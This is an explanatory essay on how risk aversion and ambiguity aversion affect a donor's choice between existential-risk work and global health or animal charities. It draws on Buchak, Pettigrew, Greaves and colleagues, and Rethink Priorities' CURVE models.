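Buchak also compares three kinds of programme. A steady increase, such as handing out malaria nets, reliably makes the world a little better. Existential insurance, such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, lowers the chance of a terrible outcome. An existential lottery, such as SpaceX's plan to colonise Mars, raises the chance of a wonderful one.

In her model, the terrible outcome has a utility of −100, the ordinary outcome 0 and the wonderful outcome 100. The insurance makes the terrible outcome one percentage point less likely, and the lottery makes the wonderful outcome one percentage point more likely. The steady programme adds slightly more than one unit to the utility of the ordinary outcome. Each programme adds one unit of expected utility, so a risk-neutral donor is indifferent among them.

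A risk-averse donor ranks the insurance first, the steady programme second and the lottery last. For example, if the terrible and wonderful outcomes each start with a 10% chance, then with r(q) = q² the insurance is worth 1.81 units, the steady programme 1 and the lottery 0.21. A risk-seeking donor ranks them in the opposite order. Neither donor ranks the steady programme first, which Buchak finds surprising, since people often choose such programmes to play safe.

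An exception is a donor so cautious that they care only about the worst possible outcome. They may prefer a health programme that would leave people slightly better off even in a nuclear war, because the insurance makes war less likely but doesn't reduce the harm if it happens. Buchak also notes that many people give very small chances more weight than their probabilities warrant, which could draw them to the lottery. Her ranking assumes that the three programmes are equally good on average. In the running example they are far from equal, so even a risk-seeking donor might choose the extinction grant over saving the 200 lives.

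### When the probabilities are unclear

Ambiguity aversion gives a donor a better reason to choose the steady programme. Buchak models it by taking all the probabilities the donor considers possible and averaging the lowest and highest expected utilities they produce:

value = (1 − α) × lowest + α × highest

An ambiguity-averse donor has an α below 0.5. Suppose the insurance might lower the chance of disaster by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. With α = 0.25, the insurance has a value of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.75 units, less than the steady programme's one unit. The lottery's value also falls to 0.75 units if its effect is equally uncertain, because this kind of aversion doesn't depend on whether a programme improves good outcomes or bad ones.

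If the donor is averse to both risk and ambiguity, the lottery still comes last, but the choice between the other two depends on which aversion is stronger. Take a doner who uses r(q) = q² and always assumes the least favourable probability (α = 0). If the insurance might reduce the risk by as little as 0.5 percentage points, she values it at about 0.90 units and chooses the steady programme. If the reduction is at least 0.6 points, she values the insurance at about 1.08 units and chooses it instead.

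In this model, only the effect of the programme is ambiguous. But people also disagree about how likely extinction is without the grant, and a donor who cares about the world's total value may want protection against that uncertainty too. Suppose she thinks the risk of extinction could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and that the grant would remove one part in 100,000 of whatever the risk is. (At 10%, this is the one-in-a-million reduction from the running example.) The grant would save 800 lives in expectation at the low end and 16,000 at the high end. If she judges the world by its lowest expected value, she assumes a 20% risk both with and without the grant, so she values the grant at 16,000 lives. A donor averse to ambiguity in her own impact would value it at only 800.

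### Futures worse than extinction

All of this assumes that survival is good. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a case in which it might not be. He imagines a donor who can keep her money or give it to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund works to reduce the risk of extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

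Pettigrew measures how good a future is by adding up human pleasure and subtracting pain. One unit is a year of extraordinarily happy life for one person. He considers four futures:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy, with 10 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
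| Long and miserable, with 10 billion people for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A gift to either charity changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. A gift to the Happy Future Fund therefore makes both the happy and the miserable future more likely. Since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the gift adds about a billion units of expected value. Saving 100 young children would add only about 7,000 years of life.

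Suppose the donor uses the weighting function r(q) = q^1.5. She is moderately risk-averse, valuing an even chance of 100 units at about 35 units for certain. The happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 but gets a weight of only about 3 in 100 million. The miserable future has a probability of 10 in 100 million but gets a weight of 15 in 100 million, because it is the worst outcome. Making survival more likely raises both weights, but it raises the weight on misery by about three times as much. The donor now ranks the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. A donor with r(q) = q² ranks them the same way. Under that function, the extinction grant was worth 14,400 lives when survival could only be good.

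A donor who is averse to ambiguity but not to risk can reach the same ranking. If she judges the world by its lowest expected value and cannot rule out that the miserable future is more likely than the happy one, survival may have a negative value in that worst case.

Pettigrew also argues that even risk-neutral donors should perhaps rank the charities this way. He imagines a climber leading a roped group of eight who will all be badly hurt if she falls. Five would accept the danger for a chance at the summit and three would not, but she cannot consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give the cautious ones extra weight. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so a donor choosing for them should be cautious whatever her own attitude.

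He does not tell anyone to fund human extinction. He expects many readers to think the argument shows that something is wrong with this way of measuring value or with judging acts by their consequences. He writes "I confess, I don't know" about what to conclude.

### How robust the reversal is

Pettigrew tested his model with different figures. The reversal holds for any starting probability of extinction and for a wide range of sizes for the charity's effect. It can fail if the happy future contains goods, such as art and science, that have no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one. With r(q) = q^1.5, it holds only if these goods multiply the happy future's value by no more than about 2.5. It can also fail if both charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future there is.

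The probability of the miserable future matters more. With r(q) = q^1.5, cutting it from one in 10 million to one in 30 million makes the Happy Future Fund the best choice again. In the online discussion of his essay *Longtermism, risk and extinction*, Pettigrew agreed that the result was "reasonably sensitive" to this probability, but added that a more risk-averse donor would still favour extinction at lower probabilities. However, at one in 200 million, even a donor with the extreme function r(q) = q^10 would prefer to prevent extinction, because the ordinary good in the mediocre futures would outweigh the danger of misery.

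The model also gives those mediocre futures surprisingly little value. They make up about 99% of the probability, and together they are worth only as much as ten years of extraordinarily happy life for 10 billion people. If they were worth 200 such years, the Happy Future Fund would come first under both q^1.5 and q². Nobody has good evidence for any of these figures, so the model shows only that risk aversion could favour extinction.

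Another participant in the discussion objected that ordinary people would think it insane to destroy a probably wonderful world to avoid a one-in-10-million risk of a dreadful one. If Buchak's rule recommends this, it is a poor account of the caution it was meant to explain. Pettigrew replied that expected utility also has strange implications over such long periods, since it can favour raising the chance of a billion-year future by one in 10¹⁴ over saving a million lives today.

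### Choosing for future people

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that donors should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They argue that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent would explain more naturally why many people think the climber should turn back, though they do not claim that such a duty exists. This explanation also fits cases that Pettigrew's principle handles badly. For example, a doctor may perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient agrees to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is in general.

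A further problem is that our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, a woman can have a child in her twenties, who will be either very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child in her thirties, who will certainly be satisfied with life and will grow up to love risk. If she has the first child, that child's caution implies that she should have waited, and if she waits, the second child's love of risk implies that she should have taken the gamble.

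Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, also rejects the idea that respect for future people's attitudes to risk requires caution on their behalf. Mogensen argues that no known way of combining people's attitudes gives acceptable results when the choice affects who will exist. These objections don't affect the first half of Pettigrew's argument, since a donor may be risk-averse herself.

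### Preventing miserable futures directly

Even a donor who is very worried about a miserable future has better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working to prevent threats that could make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. A given reduction in the chance of misery is better when it raises the chance of a mediocre or happy future rather than the chance of extinction. This holds for every attitude to risk, for the same reason that everyone prefers survival in the two-outcome case.

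They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. People want children, so extinction would probably have to come through war, engineered diseases, climate change or dangerous AI. Each of these could leave survivors in a much worse world, and AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone. An attempt to hasten extinction could therefore make a miserable future more likely.

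The last example concerns Buchak's rule itself. Humanity lives on one of two planets, which have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias and a 70% chance of both becoming utopias. A dystopia is worth −100, a utopia 100 and an extinct planet zero. With r(q) = q², this gamble is not worth taking on either planet. Humanity can go extinct now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it end civilisation on the other planet too. Under the rule, going extinct now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, even though waiting seems sensible for anyone who wants to prevent such gambles. Waiting makes both a utopia and a dystopia on the other planet less likely, but the weight on the utopia falls by more than the weight on the dystopia.

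For a donor who funds AI safety, the possibility of misery affects which grants look best. If work prevents extinction but doesn't change how likely a stable tyranny is given that humanity survives, it makes both good and terrible futures more probable. Work that makes tyranny less likely doesn't have this drawback if it leaves the risk of extinction unchanged. A donor who is averse to risk in how the world turns out therefore has reason to consider what kind of future a grant would help humanity survive into, as well as how much it would lower the chance of extinction.

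## Risk aversion about the difference one makes

A donor who is risk-averse about the difference she makes will usually save the 200 lives, even if she agrees that extinction would be the worst possible outcome.

To see why, we can compare acting with doing nothing in each way the world might turn out, or state. The running example has three kinds of state:

| Without either grant | Probability | Difference made by the extinction grant | Difference made by the health programme |
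|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 90% | 0 | 200 lives |
| Humanity goes extinct, and the grant would not have stopped it | 9.9999% | 0 | 200 lives |
| Humanity goes extinct, but the grant would have stopped it | 0.0001% | 8 billion lives | 200 lives |

The table counts the 200 people as saved even if extinction comes later. A risk-neutral donor gets the same ranking of grants whether she uses these differences or the total value of the world, because she subtracts the same expected value from every option. A risk-averse donor may get different rankings from the two methods.

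### Being the cause and improving the outcome

People also use "making a difference" to mean being the person who directly does the good. Greaves and colleagues use a case about two rescuers to distinguish this from improving the outcome. Abdullah and Jacinta are each passing a pond when they see a child drowning, and there is room for only one to help. Abdullah is better placed, but Jacinta wants to do good herself, so she jumps in before he can.

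Suppose that Abdullah would save the child 95% of the time and Jacinta 80% of the time, and that he would succeed whenever she would. If Jacinta jumps in, there is an 80% chance that she directly saves a life, but she makes no difference in that case because Abdullah would have saved the child anyway. There is also a 15% chance that the child dies when Abdullah would have succeeded, which is a difference of minus one life. A donor who wants to improve the outcome would therefore let Abdullah jump in.

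In a talk on the same work, Greaves applies the distinction to careers. An animal lover who takes a job at a bank and donates enough to hire three shelter workers would help more animals than if she worked in a shelter herself, though only indirectly. Similarly, a foundation that funds a project another foundation was about to fund is a direct cause of everything the project achieves, but the difference it makes is only whatever the other foundation does with the money it saves. From here on, "the difference a donor makes" means the improvement in the outcome.

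### Mustafa and Evie

Greaves and colleagues use two donors to show how risk aversion of this kind affects giving. One of them, Mustafa, has $1,000 to give to either the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bednets and mainly saves young children's lives, or the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms and mainly helps them stay in school. He thinks the malaria charity does slightly more good on average, but that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run.

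Mustafa's doubts about bednets are quite different from his doubts about deworming, so we can treat the two charities' chances of success as independent. If he gives everything to one charity, he has a 50% chance of doing no good. If he splits the money, he does no good only if both charities fail, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. By splitting, he would give up a little expected good for a better chance of doing some. Tomasik and Snowden (2019, *Should we give to more than one charity?*) both favour giving to only one charity in simple cases like this.

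Evie, whose $1,000 would have a one in a trillion trillion chance of deciding whether humanity survives, gives it to global health instead. That is the chance that her gift makes the difference, while extinction itself may be quite likely. If $3,000 of bednets saves one life, her gift to prevent extinction would have to protect more than about 3 × 10²³ lives to have the higher expected value. The 8 billion people now alive are far too few, so she must be counting an immense number of future people. Her odds per dollar are also a million billion times worse than those in the running example, and a later section compares them with donors' own estimates.

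Nobody seems to have measured how common these preferences are. Greaves and colleagues describe them as anecdotal. Buchak notes that effective altruists often discuss why people split their donations, but she could not find sources showing that people do so even when each further dollar would do as much good as the last.

### Two formulas

One way to model this aversion is to apply Buchak's rule to the difference made instead of the total value of the world. Rethink Priorities calls the result difference-making risk-weighted expected utility. The formula is the same as before, with the possible differences d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on in place of the utilities:

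value = d₁ + r(P₂)(d₂ − d₁) + r(P₃)(d₃ − d₂) + …

The extinction grant makes a difference of either zero or 8 billion lives. With r(q) = q², its value is 0.000001² × 8,000,000,000, or 0.008 weighted lives. The health programme is certain to save 200 lives, so its value remains 200, which is 25,000 times the grant's.

The other way is to apply a utility function that flattens as the difference made grows. Greaves and colleagues use the square root as an illustration. With it, the extinction grant has an expected utility of 0.000001 × √8,000,000,000, or about 0.09, compared with √200, or about 14, for the health programme.

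These two formulas give the same answer when a donor chooses between a certain benefit and an all-or-nothing gamble, because one formula's scores are the squares of the other's (0.09 and 14 become 0.008 and 200). Under either formula, the donor would fund the extinction grant only if it raised the chance of survival by at least about one in 6,300, or if success would save at least 200 trillion people. A donor who counts enough future generations can therefore be quite risk-averse about her own impact and still choose the long shot.

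The formulas give different results for Mustafa. Suppose that $500 given to either charity does one unit of good if the charity works. With r(q) = q², giving everything to one charity is worth 0.5² × 2, or 0.5 units. Splitting the money gives him a 75% chance of doing at least one unit of good and a 25% chance of doing two, which is worth 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625 units. He would split the money evenly unless the malaria charity, when it worked, did more than 1.5 times as much good as the deworming charity. With square-root utility, the malaria charity would have to do about 2.4 times as much good before he stopped splitting evenly.

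Uncertainty about the rest of the world often removes a donor's reason to split her money, as discussed in the last section, but it cannot do so for Mustafa. Buchak points out that a donor who wants to make the most difference by definition treats the status quo as equally good in every state, since doing nothing always makes a difference of zero. Her grants are therefore never small gambles against a large, uncertain background, and she stays risk-averse about them however small they are.

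Even mild aversion is enough to make a donor choose the health programme. Suppose she can either save 10 people for certain or take a gamble that might save 1,000. A risk-neutral donor takes the gamble if the chance of success is above 1%, and a donor with r(q) = q² takes it only above 10%. A donor whose threshold is about 2.6%, which corresponds to a weighting function of roughly q^1.27, would be almost exactly indifferent between the extinction grant and the 200 lives. Many people who consider themselves only a little cautious would probably want better odds than that.

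### Why the same caution gives opposite answers

With r(q) = q² and a 90% chance of survival without the grant, the extinction grant was worth about 14,400 weighted lives to a donor who is risk-averse about how the world turns out. A donor who applies the same function to the difference she makes values it at 0.008 weighted lives. Her valuation is lower by a factor of 1.8 million, although the two donors agree on the probabilities and the value of each life.

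The donor who cares about the world sees the chance of survival rise from 90% to 90.0001%. The function q² is steep there, so the increase gets almost twice its ordinary weight. The donor who cares about her own impact sees the chance of saving 8 billion people rise from zero to one in a million. The function is almost flat near zero, so the same increase gets almost no weight. Her valuation also doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. She would value a grant that cut the risk by 0.0001 percentage points at 0.008 lives, whether the starting risk was 1% or 90%.

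But her valuation does depend on how many grants she considers at once. Suppose she could make 25,000 of these grants, for $25 billion, and together they would lower the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points. With r(q) = q², the whole programme is worth 0.025² × 8 billion, or 5 million weighted lives. If the health programme could grow to the same size without diminishing returns, it would save 5 million people. She would then be indifferent between the two programmes, but she would reject every extinction grant if she judged them one at a time. Someone who cares about the difference she makes therefore has to decide whether she means the difference made by each gift or by a lifetime of giving.

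### Averting a catastrophe or making one less likely

Rethink Priorities notes that it is also unclear what counts as making a difference when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. It could mean averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or only making one less likely. A woman who fits a smoke alarm in her neighbour's house may feel she has done something for him even if the house never catches fire. In the first sense, though, she has made a difference only if there is a fire and the alarm saves him.

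The calculations so far use the stricter standard, which counts a grant as making a difference only if it actually prevents extinction. If lowering the probability of extinction counts in itself, the extinction grant is no longer a gamble, because it is certain to reduce the risk by one in a million. That reduction is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, so even an extremely risk-averse donor will prefer it to saving 200 people.

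In practice, a donor would not know how far her grant lowers the risk, so she would still face a gamble. Suppose there is an even chance that the grant lowers the risk by two in a million and an even chance that it does nothing. With r(q) = q², the grant is worth 0.5² × 16,000, or 4,000 lives, and she still funds it. Suppose instead that it has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one in 10,000 and otherwise does nothing. The average reduction is still one in a million, but the grant is now worth 0.01² × 800,000, or 80 lives, and she chooses the health programme.

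Her view of the grant therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties she counts against it. A donor to AI safety research might feel she has made a difference if the developers of a dangerous system adopt a method she paid for, even if no disaster would have happened without it. She would then count the chance that the research fails or goes unused, but not the chance that it was never needed. Rethink Priorities has built models for both ways of counting, and a later section covers what they imply for real causes.

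### Ambiguity in one's own difference

Donors may also dislike not knowing how likely they are to make a difference. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard illustration of this ambiguity aversion in 1961. In the version Greaves and colleagues use, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Somchai chooses which urn to draw from and wins $100 if he draws a ball of a particular colour.

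Many people prefer the urn with known proportions, whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities can explain this. If Somchai prefers the known urn when black wins, he must think black has less than a 50% chance in the other urn. If he also prefers it when red wins, he must think the same about red. But every ball is black or red, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

The model of ambiguity aversion from the last section, known as alpha-maxmin, can explain his choice. A donor who cares about her own impact applies it to the difference she makes, with α as the weight on the highest expected difference. (Greaves and colleagues put α on the lowest value instead, so their ambiguity-averse people have an α above 0.5 rather than below it.)

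If Somchai thinks the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60% and his α is 0.25, he values a bet on black at 0.75 × $40 + 0.25 × $60, or $45. He values the same bet on the known urn at $50.

This attitude gives donors another reason to split their efforts. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Catalina can befriend either of two political parties before an election, and the closer she is to the winner, the more good she can do afterwards, in proportion. Suppose each party's chance of winning could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and that she would do 10 units of good if she had devoted all her effort to the winner. Backing one party then does between 3 and 7 units of good in expectation, which she values at 4 units if her α is 0.25. Dividing her effort equally does 5 units whoever wins. But if she disliked ambiguity in how well the country does, she would tend to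 befriend only the party likely to govern worse, because her help would limit the damage most if that party won.

Greaves and colleagues think the same attitude could draw donors away from work to prevent extinction. Good evidence constrains the probabilities for carefully chosen health programmes, but estimates for work on dangers such as AI and nuclear war rely much more on guesswork. They make an exception for asteroids, where the evidence is better. In the running example, though, ambiguity alone has little effect. If the grant might reduce the risk by anything from zero to two in a million, a donor with an α of 0.25 values it at 4,000 lives, 20 times as much as the health programme. She would choose the health programme only if her α were below 0.0125, which would make her almost entirely pessimistic.

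The chance of doing harm matters much more. Suppose the grant might raise the risk of extinction by one in a million or lower it by as much as three in a million. The midpoint is still a reduction of one in a million. But the expected difference now ranges from minus 8,000 lives to 24,000, so a donor with an α of 0.25 values the grant at zero and saves the 200 people. A funder who worries that safety research could speed up the development of dangerous AI is in roughly this position.

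Health programmes have uncertain effects too. Saving 200 people changes who is born later and what they do. Greaves and colleagues mention the objection that these remote effects are at least as ambiguous as those of work on extinction risk. A donor who took these effects seriously might be unwilling to fund either grant.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

These calculations depend on knowing what would happen if the donor did nothing, and it isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. Greaves suggests leaving the money in the bank or spending it on very expensive coffee. But a donor with money in the bank may well give it away next year. If she would have funded the same health programme then, giving today only brings the benefit forward. Greaves and colleagues accept a baseline of doing nothing for the sake of argument, and say that if the idea is incoherent or morally irrelevant, that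 counts against preferences that rely on it.

The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking. Suppose a foundation has arranged to make the extinction grant, and its director treats that plan as her baseline. If she switches to the health programme, she saves 200 more people in almost every state. In one state in a million, however, she lets humanity go extinct when the grant would have saved it. With r(q) = q², switching is worth (200 − 8,000,000,000) + 0.999999² × 8,000,000,000, or about −15,800 weighted lives, so she keeps the extinction grant. If her baseline were the health programme, switching to the extinction grant would be worth about −200 weighted lives, so she would keep the health programme.

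Greaves and colleagues mention that one could compare each option directly with its rivals, without a fixed baseline. They say that a risk-averse donor's preferences would then be cyclic. In the example above, each grant would be worse than the other. They also doubt that this kind of comparison is what people mean by making a difference.

*Better difference-making views*, a forum essay by someone with considerable sympathy for this kind of risk aversion, criticises the fixed baseline on similar grounds. Anyone who judges options only by their consequences has no reason to treat inaction or an existing plan as special. The essay also argues that the baseline may lead donors to do nothing. Suppose that exactly one of two options, acting or doing nothing, will set off a tornado through some unpredictable chain of events, and that each is equally likely to be the one that does. The chance of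 a tornado is 50% either way. But acting is as likely to cause a tornado as to prevent one, so a donor averse to risk in her own impact will refuse to act.

The health programme has the same problem. Suppose saving the 200 people also has remote effects that are equally likely to save 1,000 other lives or cause 1,000 deaths. The programme still saves 200 lives on average, but the difference it makes is now either 1,200 or −800. With r(q) = q², it is worth −800 + 0.25 × 2,000 = −300, so the donor prefers to keep her money.

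The essay considers several remedies. One is to use as the baseline a random choice among the available options, which favours none of them in advance. But the ranking of two grants could then depend on what else the donor might have funded, and the essay concedes that the idea is rather contrived. Another is to use each option as the baseline in turn and combine the results. Some versions of this favour long shots even more than risk neutrality does, because they give the most weight to the comparison in which choosing the safe option lets the disaster happen.

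The essay also suggests an S-shaped utility function, which gives less than proportional weight to large losses as well as large gains. For example, a donor could value a gain at the square root of its size and a loss at minus the square root of its size. Switching from the extinction grant to the health programme is then worth about 14, and switching the other way about −14, so she saves the 200 people whichever plan she starts with. But she is no longer cautious about doing harm, and would rather take an even chance of causing 200 deaths than cause 100 for certain.

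## Rethink Priorities' models of risk-averse giving

In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, built a computer model to see how much each kind of risk aversion matters for causes that donors actually fund. Her study is part of the organisation's series *The CURVE Sequence*, which questions two ideas common among effective altruists: that donors should maximise expected value, and that doing so means putting existential risk ahead of everything else. Rethink Priorities said in introducing the series that it was not defending any particular way of dividing money among causes.

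### What the study compares

Duffy compared work on existential risk with five other projects. The two in global health are buying bednets through the Against Malaria Foundation and campaigning for road safety laws in developing countries, which has about a 24% chance of success. The other three, which would help farmed animals, are campaigns to get hens out of cages, equipment to stun shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce harmful ammonia in shrimp farm water.

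She measured benefits in disability-adjusted life years averted, each equivalent to the loss of one year of full health. For animals, she multiplied the benefit by the chance that the animal is sentient and by the intensity of its experiences relative to a human's. In the model, hens have a 75% to 95% chance of being sentient, and shrimp have about a 40% chance on average. The model repeatedly draws uncertain figures like these from a range to produce a spread of possible results for each $1,000 spent.

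The study includes two kinds of existential risk project, one "conservative" and one "risky". The risky one is less likely to have any effect and less certain to push the risk in the right direction, but has a larger effect on average. Duffy tested each with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years and again with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. For a donor who wants to avert a catastrophe, the benefit lasts until some other event would have undone it. For a donor who counts changes in probability, it lasts as long as the change in risk does.

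### Four rules for risk-averse donors

Duffy used Buchak's rule to model a donor who is risk-averse about how the world turns out. She defined eight states of the world, based on whether hens are sentient and suffering, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. A project's value is the amount it adds to the risk-weighted value of the world.

For a donor who wants to make a difference, Duffy used the risk-weighted rule from the last section, which she devised with her colleague, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck. She also tried a version of weighted linear utility that Bottomley and Williamson published in 2023. This rule weights outcomes by how good or bad they are, rather than by their rank as Buchak's does. Doubling the payoff of a long shot therefore less than doubles its value, and doubling a possible harm more than doubles the penalty.

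Both of these difference-making rules use the stricter standard from the last section, so an existential risk project counts only if it actually averts or causes a catastrophe. Duffy's remaining rule, ambiguity aversion, counts any change in the probability of catastrophe. The model produces many estimates of the expected difference a project makes, and an ambiguity-averse donor averages them with extra weight on the lowest.

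### Results

In November 2023 Duffy changed her estimate of the burden of malaria and ran the model again. She reports the new results as logarithms, and the table shows them converted to approximate benefits per $1,000. A negative figure means the donor would rather do nothing. The units differ between rules, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Risk-weighted value of the world | Risk-weighted difference made | Expected difference, mild ambiguity aversion | Expected difference, stronger ambiguity aversion |
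|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, 10,000 to 100,000 years | 100,000 | 20,000 | −200,000 | 5,000 | −130,000 |
| Conservative, 10,000 to 100,000 years | 40,000 | 8,000 | −6,300 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| Risky, 100 to 1,000 years | 1,600 | 200 | −2,000 | 50 | −1,300 |
| Conservative, 100 to 1,000 years | 630 | 80 | −63 | 400 | 320 |
| Shrimp ammonia | 1,600 | 500 | 130 | 800 | 63 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,300 | 1,300 | 630 | 800 | 630 |
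| Bednets | 20 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |

Under expected value, the long-lasting risky project is about 60 times as good as the best alternative, and the conservative one about 25 times. Under the risk-weighted value of the world, these figures fall to about 16 and 6. Duffy summarises these results as a lead of 5 to 100 times. If the benefits last only 100 to 1,000 years, existential risk work is roughly as good as cage-free campaigns under expected value, and still 30 to 80 times as good as bednets.

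The lead shrinks for a donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes, which is surprising because the same attitude raised the extinction grant in the running example from 40 to 72 times the value of the health programme. But that example had only one bad outcome, whereas Duffy's model also includes billions of hens that are probably suffering already. She finds that this existing suffering gives cage-free campaigns extra value under Buchak's rule.

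Aversion to risk in the difference one makes has a much larger effect. Even a small amount makes the risky project worse than doing nothing. The conservative project is still better than doing nothing at a low level of aversion, but not at the moderate level in the table. A donor at that moderate level would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 5% chance of saving 1,000. Even a donor who required only a 3% chance would fund none of the existential risk projects. Her caution is fairly mild, corresponding to a weighting function of about q^1.31 rather than the q² of earlier examples.

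Weighted linear utility gives nearly the same results. Cage-free campaigns do well under almost every rule and level of aversion, and become worse than doing nothing only at the highest level of weighted linear aversion that Duffy tested.

A donor who thinks that lowering the probability of catastrophe makes a difference in itself can be quite averse to ambiguity and still favour the conservative project. If its benefits are long-lasting, the conservative project is worth about 40 times as much as cage-free campaigns, even at the stronger level of aversion. The risky project is worse than doing nothing at that level.

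Risk aversion also changes rankings within a single cause. The road safety campaign is about as good as bednets in expected value, but low to moderate aversion to making no difference cuts its relative value by at least half.

### Failure, backfire and duration

In a companion study for Rethink Priorities, Duffy gave numerical inputs for twelve hypothetical existential risk projects costing $100 million each. Duffy counted only people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years. Three of the projects would lower the risk by 1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion if they succeeded, and differ mainly in how likely they are to fail or backfire. The table gives approximate benefits per $1,000.

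| Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected value | Weighted linear utility, low aversion | Expected difference, stronger ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 374 | 63 | 250 |
| 90% | 55% | 200 | −40 | 40 |
| 20% | 55% | 47 | −13 | −25 |
| Bednets, for comparison | | 19 | 16 | 16 |

The first two projects differ only in how often an effect is harmful. The extra chance of harm roughly halves the expected value, but it makes the project worse than doing nothing under weighted linear utility. The third project usually has no effect, and the harm can also be somewhat larger when it backfires. Its expected value is still more than twice that of bednets, but an ambiguity-averse donor would now reject it too.

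Another project from the companion study has a 20% chance of having any effect. If it has one, there is a 55% chance that the effect is good. Success would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 100 basis points per $1 billion, or one in 1,000 for $100 million. If a backfire would raise the risk by half as much, spending $100 million has an 11 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 4.5 in 100,000 chance of causing one.

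A world of 8 billion people lasting 150 years contains 1.2 trillion years of life. A risk-neutral donor subtracts the chance of harm from the chance of success, which leaves 6.5 in 100,000. Multiplying this by 1.2 trillion and dividing by the cost gives about 780 years of life per $1,000, close to the 806 in Duffy's simulation.

The donor with the 3% threshold applies q^1.31 to the difference she makes. Averting a catastrophe is the best outcome and very unlikely, so its weight falls from 11 in 100,000 to about 0.6 in 100,000. Causing a catastrophe is the worst outcome, so its weight rises from 4.5 in 100,000 to about 5.9 in 100,000. For her, the project is worth about −630 years of life per $1,000, compared with about −500 in Duffy's simulation.

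If the same project could fail but not backfire, this donor would value it at about 76 years of life per $1,000. That is nearly four times the value of bednets and about a tenth the value of cage-free campaigns. Under this rule, a high chance of failure can therefore make a project worse than the alternatives, but the project can be worse than doing nothing only if it might do harm.

Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, draws a similar lesson from Duffy's figures. She thinks a project that would greatly reduce the risk can withstand a small chance of success and a decent chance of backfiring, but that both matter a great deal for projects with more realistic effects. Her claim about very large reductions is true only for donors who are close to risk-neutral. One of Duffy's least plausible projects would lower the risk by 5 to 10 percentage points per $1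 billion, with the same 20% chance of having an effect and 45% chance that any effect is harmful. Its expected value is over 300 times that of bednets, yet a donor with the 3% threshold would still rather do nothing.

How long benefits last matters most to the risk-neutral donor. In the first study, making that period 100 times as long makes both existential risk projects about 60 times as valuable under expected value. But it makes the risky project about 100 times worse for the donor who is averse to risk in her own impact, because a catastrophe she caused would destroy a longer future.

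Nobody has a reliable way to choose the period. Clatterbuck describes another model in the series, by Arvo Muñoz Morán, which estimates the value of avoiding extinction under different assumptions about growth and future risk. In that model, if the present danger passes and the value of each period grows very quickly, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it is with constant risk and no growth.

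### Objections to the models

The forum essay *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* praises the series but defends risk-neutral giving. Its author is unsure which decision rule is right, so he would give each rule a probability and choose the option with the highest average score. Since he finds risk neutrality the most convincing rule, he expects existential risk work to dominate his giving as long as its expected value is large enough.

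Duffy's results make this less certain. The averaging method needs a common unit across rules, and her scores do not have one. If we compare them anyway, the long-lasting risky project scores 100,000 under expected value and −200,000 for the moderately risk-averse donor who wants to make a difference. Someone unsure which of these two rules to follow would need to be more than two-thirds confident in risk neutrality for the project to beat doing nothing. The argument works better for the conservative project, which scores 40,000 and −6,300 under the same two rules.

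The essay also objects that the series treats existential risk work as one kind of activity. It reports Muñoz Morán's view that a reduction in risk is unlikely to last more than 50 years, which is half the low end of Duffy's shorter range. But the effects of some projects might last much longer. The essay's main example is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If whoever builds it first can set the world's values for a very long time, there may be only one chance to influence the result. The author calls this speculative and adds that humanity might go extinct later anyway.

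A lasting effect of this kind would greatly increase the expected value of an AI grant, but it would not persuade a donor who is worried about doing harm. If an attempt to influence who builds the technology could help the wrong side, the harm would last as long as the benefit.

Duffy also assumes that every existential risk project does more good than harm on average, and that a backfire is never larger than a success. Both assumptions favour existential risk work. She assumes that health and animal projects have little chance of doing harm, which favours them under rules that give harm extra weight. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* questions this for global health, because people whose lives are saved may eat farmed animals, and the animals' suffering could outweigh the benefit. If Duffy had included that possibility, her difference-making rules might have ranked bednets below doing nothing too.

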